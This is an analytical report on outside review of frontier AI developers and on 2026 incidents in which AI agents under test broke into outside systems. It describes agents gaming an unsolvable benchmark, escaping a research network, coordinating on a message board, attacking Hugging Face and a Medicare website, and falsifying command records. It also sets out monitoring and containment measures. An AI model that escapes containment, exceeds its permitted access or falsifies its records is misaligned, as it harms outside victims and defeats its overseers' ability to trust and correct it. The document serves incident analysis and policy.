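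Two California bills address the reviewers themselves rather than a duty to hire them. AB 1405, by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would require AI auditors to register with the state and give people a way to report their misconduct. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state approve private organisations to certify AI models, and given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. This protection would strongly encourage developers to accept review. It would also be risky if certifiers competed for business by being lenient, because a weak certificate would reassure the public and make it harder for victims to sue.

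In the European Union, a developer that follows the Code of Practice must generally have independent outsiders evaluate a model with systemic risk. Exceptions include cases where the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or where the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. The second exception is understandable in such a small field, but it means a shortage of reviewers weakens the law as well as the voluntary arrangements.

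In Congress, the original FRONTIER Act would have put Illinois's approach in doubt, but Lori Trahan's November version would let stricter state audit rules stand.

### Every reviewer is another way in

Sharing a company's secrets with outside reviewers increases the risk that they will leak. Suppose each reviewing organisation has a 2% chance per year of a break-in that exposes sensitive material, and that these risks are independent. A company with four reviewers then has about an 8% chance per year of at least one such break-in. The 2% figure is invented, but attackers do look for the weakest partner, and people had already gained access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview through a vendor.

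In August, METR (2026) described in detail two incidents of its own. In the first, a researcher with no access to sensitive material was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. The app that controlled the agents, which AI had largely written, was supposed to require a login, but a flaw silently disabled the login and left the server open to the internet for several days. In March an attacker found the server, asked one of the agents for its access key, and got the key.

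METR's staff didn't notice the theft for three weeks because they were used to heavy traffic and strange error messages, their dashboard didn't show all the relevant requests, and nobody was paying a bill that might have looked too high. The key gave access only to public models, so the damage was mostly financial. If the key had belonged to a researcher who was testing an unreleased model without safeguards, the thief could have used that model for three weeks.

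The second incident came closer to confidential material. In May, attackers used AI agents to look for weaknesses in METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff into giving up their passwords. During the same period, METR had accidentally exposed a database through its public website. The database was supposed to contain nothing sensitive, but someone had included some sensitive model data by mistake. An independent security researcher found the flaw and reported it. The attackers had briefly probed the same access point, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw or read any private data.

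METR responded by hiring a head of security, separating its public website from its internal systems, making its credentials expire sooner and adding alarms for unusual key use. It called both incidents near misses. Its openness is to its credit, but its account shows that a respected reviewer made fairly basic mistakes while holding material that several frontier developers consider highly sensitive.

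Some of METR's existing rules probably limited the damage. In February METR (2026) described six levels of confidentiality, from public to information that only a few of its own staff may know. Each unreleased model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when everyone in the conversation knows which model they mean. Only the people who evaluate a model can see its answers. New staff practise deflecting awkward questions, and METR warns them about less obvious leaks, such as the title of a calendar entry on a meeting-room screen or a bet on a public forecasting site.

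These rules resemble the compartments that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend for a developer's own secrets, and they have a similar drawback. METR tells its staff not to use non-public information when commenting on AI companies, except in official publications. An evaluator who sees something worrying therefore can't warn the public directly, and has to rely on METR and its agreement with the company to get the finding published.

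When reviewers work on the company's premises and equipment, as METR does at Anthropic and as OpenAI plans for its assessors, confidential files stay protected by the company's own security. But a company can usually monitor its own laptops, so it might be able to see which files the reviewers open and work out what they suspect before they finish.

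## How the measures performed in the agent incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents from several frontier developers got into other organisations' computer systems without permission, mostly while the developers or outside testers were evaluating them. The incidents tested security, disclosure and outside review together, because the developers had to contain the agents, tell the people affected and let outsiders check their account of events.

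### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the filters that block hacking requests. The other was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never intended to release. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into software through a particular flaw and bring back a hidden string of text as proof. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access.

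Many agents had no honest way to pass the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) cites an estimate by the test's creators that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into in the intended way. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They exploited flaws in OpenAI's research network, reached the internet and set up a shared message board.

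OpenAI had several warnings before the attack. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found agents communicating there. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, on-call staff saw no need to stop the test. A week later the agents' traffic crashed a shared service, and OpenAI discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. The leaders handling that problem didn't know about the message board. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents were online again.

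Between 11 and 13 July, roughly 700 agents attacked Hugging Face. They ran commands on 41 of its production servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's daily totals add up to 17,613 actions, according to the commentator Dubach. METR concluded that the agents were mainly looking for information about how ExploitGym scored them. Most already had the hidden text, but in their reasoning they assumed there would also be a check on how they had obtained it. OpenAI didn't run that check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

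Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and cut the agents off on 13 July. It reported the attack to law enforcement and published a notice on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its own data.

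On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring detected unusual use of credentials inside its systems. Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face again on 20 July. The companies compared evidence and realised that they were probably investigating the same agents. OpenAI publicly admitted its role on 21 July and published its technical report on 26 August, the same day that METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research published theirs.

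### Medicare and the other cases

On 18 June (19 June in Australia), another internal OpenAI agent broke into a website with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The agent was researching medical spending in an internal test. When the site blocked some of its requests, it got around the blocks, read non-public files and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI and the Australian government both say they have no evidence that it reached patient records.

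OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), but OpenAI didn't tell Australia until 10 September. That was 84 days after the break-in (83 if both dates are in Australian time). ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". OpenAI emailed the warning at 2.42 a.m. to an inbox for tips from the public, where nobody saw it for almost 36 hours. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office heard nine days after the email, and he announced the breach on 24 September.

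Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that this happened in misconfigured tests dating back to April, so the first case came at least three months before the public disclosure. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's obligations to its nonprofit parent, reports that Meta's models have also entered other organisations' systems.

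Two of OpenAI's outside testers had similar problems, which OpenAI (2026) described in August. Britain's AISI gave agents live internet access during simulated attacks so that they could download tools. In 19 cases, agents went beyond what AISI had intended. Two of these cases involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another developer's models. AISI had not told the agents exactly what they could do online, which it thinks may have contributed. The testing company Irregular told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a configuration error. A fictional target in the test happened to have the same name as a real website, and the model hacked the real one.

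| Case (all 2026) | Event | Discovery | Discovered by | Notice | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By 13 July; OpenAI saw the link on 20 July | Hugging Face | To Hugging Face, 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI |
| Medicare website | 18 June | By 12 August | OpenAI | To Australia, 10 September | 24 September by Australia |
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | — | — | — | 30 July by Anthropic |
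| AISI's tests | Began 25 July | 28 July | AISI | To OpenAI, 3 August | 4 August by OpenAI |
| Irregular's tests | — | By 29 July | Irregular | To OpenAI, 29 July; to victims, — | 4 August by OpenAI |

A dash marks a detail missing from the accounts named above.

OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents on the day it made the connection, but waited at least 29 days after recording the Medicare break-in to tell the server's owner. One difference is that Hugging Face already knew about the attack and had gone public, so OpenAI had little to gain by keeping quiet. This doesn't prove that OpenAI delayed in the Medicare case for its own benefit. It found that case in a review of billions of test and training runs, which probably produced many other leads to check. Still, 29 days is a long time to know about a flaw in a government server without reporting it.

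### Keeping agents in

Many of the measures that protect model weights are designed for an attacker who has to get in and copy out a huge file. OpenAI's agents were already inside, had permission to run code and needed to send only short messages. A cap of 2 megabytes a second on outgoing data would make the theft of a one-terabyte model take almost six days. If each of the 17,613 actions against Hugging Face sent 10 kilobytes (an invented figure), the same cap would let all that traffic out in about a minute and a half.

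Some controls work against both thieves and agents. The ratings below are rough judgements based on these cases.

| Control | Against theft of weights | Against agents reaching outside systems |
|---|---|---|
| Network with no outside connections | Strong | Strong |
| Separate logins with few permissions | Useful | Useful |
| Logs that intruders can't alter, and staff ready to stop an operation | Useful | Useful |
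| Cap on outgoing data | Strong for large models | Weak |
| Encrypted weights; two people to approve copying | Strong | Weak, unless an agent tries to copy itself |
| Guards and staff vetting | Useful | Almost none |
| Monitoring of models' written reasoning | Weak | Useful while the reasoning is readable |

The strongest shared control is a network with no outside connections. In the SL5 design by Thiergart and colleagues, agents that took over several machines would still have no route to Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents accidentally carried out part of RAND's self-copying test for SL4 when they tried to reach the internet, and OpenAI's research network failed that part. OpenAI had never claimed SL4 protection for the network, but was using it to test agents that were unusually persistent hackers.

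OpenAI already had a system that monitors models' written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This claim is plausible but somewhat generous, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring with hindsight from the investigation. An alert is also useful only if someone acts on it, and on 27 June staff received one but let the test continue.

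Better containment of agents would also protect model weights, because a human thief would want much the same access that the agents gained. By 19 July, agents had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters and could reach stored credentials. OpenAI does not mention any copying of weights in its summary.

### Did California require a report?

Three of SB 53's four categories of critical safety incident clearly don't cover these cases, even if every model involved counts as a frontier model. OpenAI's agents were arguably out of control for days, but the categories for loss of control and access to weights both require an injury, and no one has reported one. Nobody has claimed losses large enough to count as catastrophic under the law, which rules out the third category.

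Deception is the difficult category, and it is easy to overlook because Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists only the other three in its summary of the law. METR found clear evidence that agents had faked records in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it examined, making it look as though they were running one command when they were running another.

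OpenAI could argue that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer rather than its staff. The fakes METR found were also small trials, which may not show "materially increased catastrophic risk". California could reply that the agents were learning to falsify the records investigators would need, and that evading a developer's control is part of the law's definition of catastrophic risk. A state official said on 10 August the attack fell below the reporting threshold, but METR published its findings about the faked records 16 days later. No court appears to have ruled on the question.

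The other cases were probably not reportable. The Medicare agent got round the Australian government's blocks, and the model in Irregular's test confused a real website with a fictional one, but neither is known to have deceived OpenAI. OpenAI's account of the AISI tests describes forbidden actions but no attempt to deceive the developer. Anthropic blamed misconfigured tests, so it would probably have had to report only if its models had also deceived it.

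A reporting duty might not have helped the victims, because reports under SB 53 go to California. If the Medicare break-in had counted as a reportable incident and OpenAI had discovered it on 12 August, the report would have been due on 27 August. California would then have known about the break-in two weeks before Australia did, but SB 53 would not have required it to pass the warning on.

California can also fine a company for breaking its own safety framework. But Not For Private Gain points out that the framework OpenAI wrote to comply with SB 53 mostly covers externally deployed models. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework also covers internal deployment, but breaches of it are harder to punish.

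### What METR found, and what it could not see

Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI. They didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, so their account is a separate interpretation, but it relies on OpenAI's records.

OpenAI's summary describes a "swarm" of agents but doesn't give its size. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents exchanging over 70,000 messages and files on the message board. Of 533 agents already active there when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined it, which makes it hard to blame a handful of faulty agents. METR also documented the faked records, which OpenAI's summary doesn't mention. These records matter for all outside review because investigators normally use an agent's records to find out what it did.

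METR could partly check whether OpenAI had given it complete data. OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied almost 1,200 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that their data included the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. This made it much less likely that OpenAI had left out a large group of badly behaved agents.

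OpenAI also set important limits on what METR could examine and publish. METR could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the message boards in May and the later break-in to OpenAI's own cluster. The agreed questions did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether the safeguards were adequate or how well OpenAI had responded. METR couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly or question the research model, which OpenAI had also withdrawn from its own researchers. OpenAI could redact non-public information and allowed METR to quote only thirty passages of the agents' raw reasoning.

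Because of the amount of data, METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. One of the model's analyses didn't make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. METR didn't catch the model lying, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed.

The limits on the investigation mattered most for judging OpenAI's own conduct. METR could establish what the agents had done, but the public learned from OpenAI that staff had seen no need to stop the test on 27 June. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* complained that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms while taking credit for an independent inquiry. The reader wanted a law compelling access after serious incidents, like that of the NTSB, the American agency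 that investigates transport accidents. METR also wants fuller inquiries. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, these could take weeks or months, and would trace misbehaviour back to training and assess whether the developer's fixes address the cause.

### What changed afterwards

OpenAI stopped ExploitGym on 20 July and initially cut off all outgoing connections from that part of its research network. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model. It now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. This pause rule addresses the mistake of 27 June well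 because it makes stopping the default.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at an Australian parliamentary hearing on 6 October. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, he said the company would now notify victims immediately, even if it had only partial information. He also said it was reviewing agent tests back to November 2025 and would support mandatory reporting.

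There was already some evidence that the new approach worked. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that in the previous week OpenAI had told the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. That is far better than 83 days. Kwon credited alarms that go off when a model in training misuses the internet. But an OpenAI agent had apparently hacked a government again, so the company seems to have made more progress on detection and disclosure than on containment.

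Anthropic told the same hearing that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breaches of Australian government websites. The Australian government is considering new rules, and the Medicare case has strengthened its argument for an AI safety law in 2027.

Outside review has changed less. OpenAI said it would set clearer rules with its testing partners on internet access, monitoring and incident reporting. The embedded assessments it announced in November give some reviewers more time than METR had in August. But these assessments are voluntary, and no outsider has a general right to investigate future incidents at OpenAI.

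### Did the system work?

Supporters of current practice can argue that these failures came to light and that companies published embarrassing details about them. AISI contained the activity in its tests within about an hour of detecting it. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in itself. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the Australian government's systems had missed it. OpenAI also corrected its public account as it learned more. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that dated corrections are not a failure of public reporting, because readers can see what changed.

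Not For Private Gain is harsher, calling the Hugging Face attack foreseeable and avoidable. It stresses that OpenAI recognised its own models about a week later, and only after Hugging Face had gone public. Luck did play a part, because the alert on 19 July came from agents interfering with OpenAI's own systems, which was unrelated to how they had attacked Hugging Face. If they had left those systems alone, OpenAI might have taken much longer to notice. But Hugging Face's public notice may have mattered less than the critics suggest, because OpenAI found the stolen credentials among the agents' files and would probably have contacted Hugging Face anyway.

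The critics' view fits the Medicare case better. OpenAI found that break-in almost two months after it happened, during a review partly prompted by the Hugging Face attack, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal*. If Hugging Face had not caught the agents, Australia might have waited even longer for a warning.

Both views are based on the incidents that people happened to find. OpenAI disclosed six more cases of misbehaving agents in mid-September, and in October it was still searching its older records.
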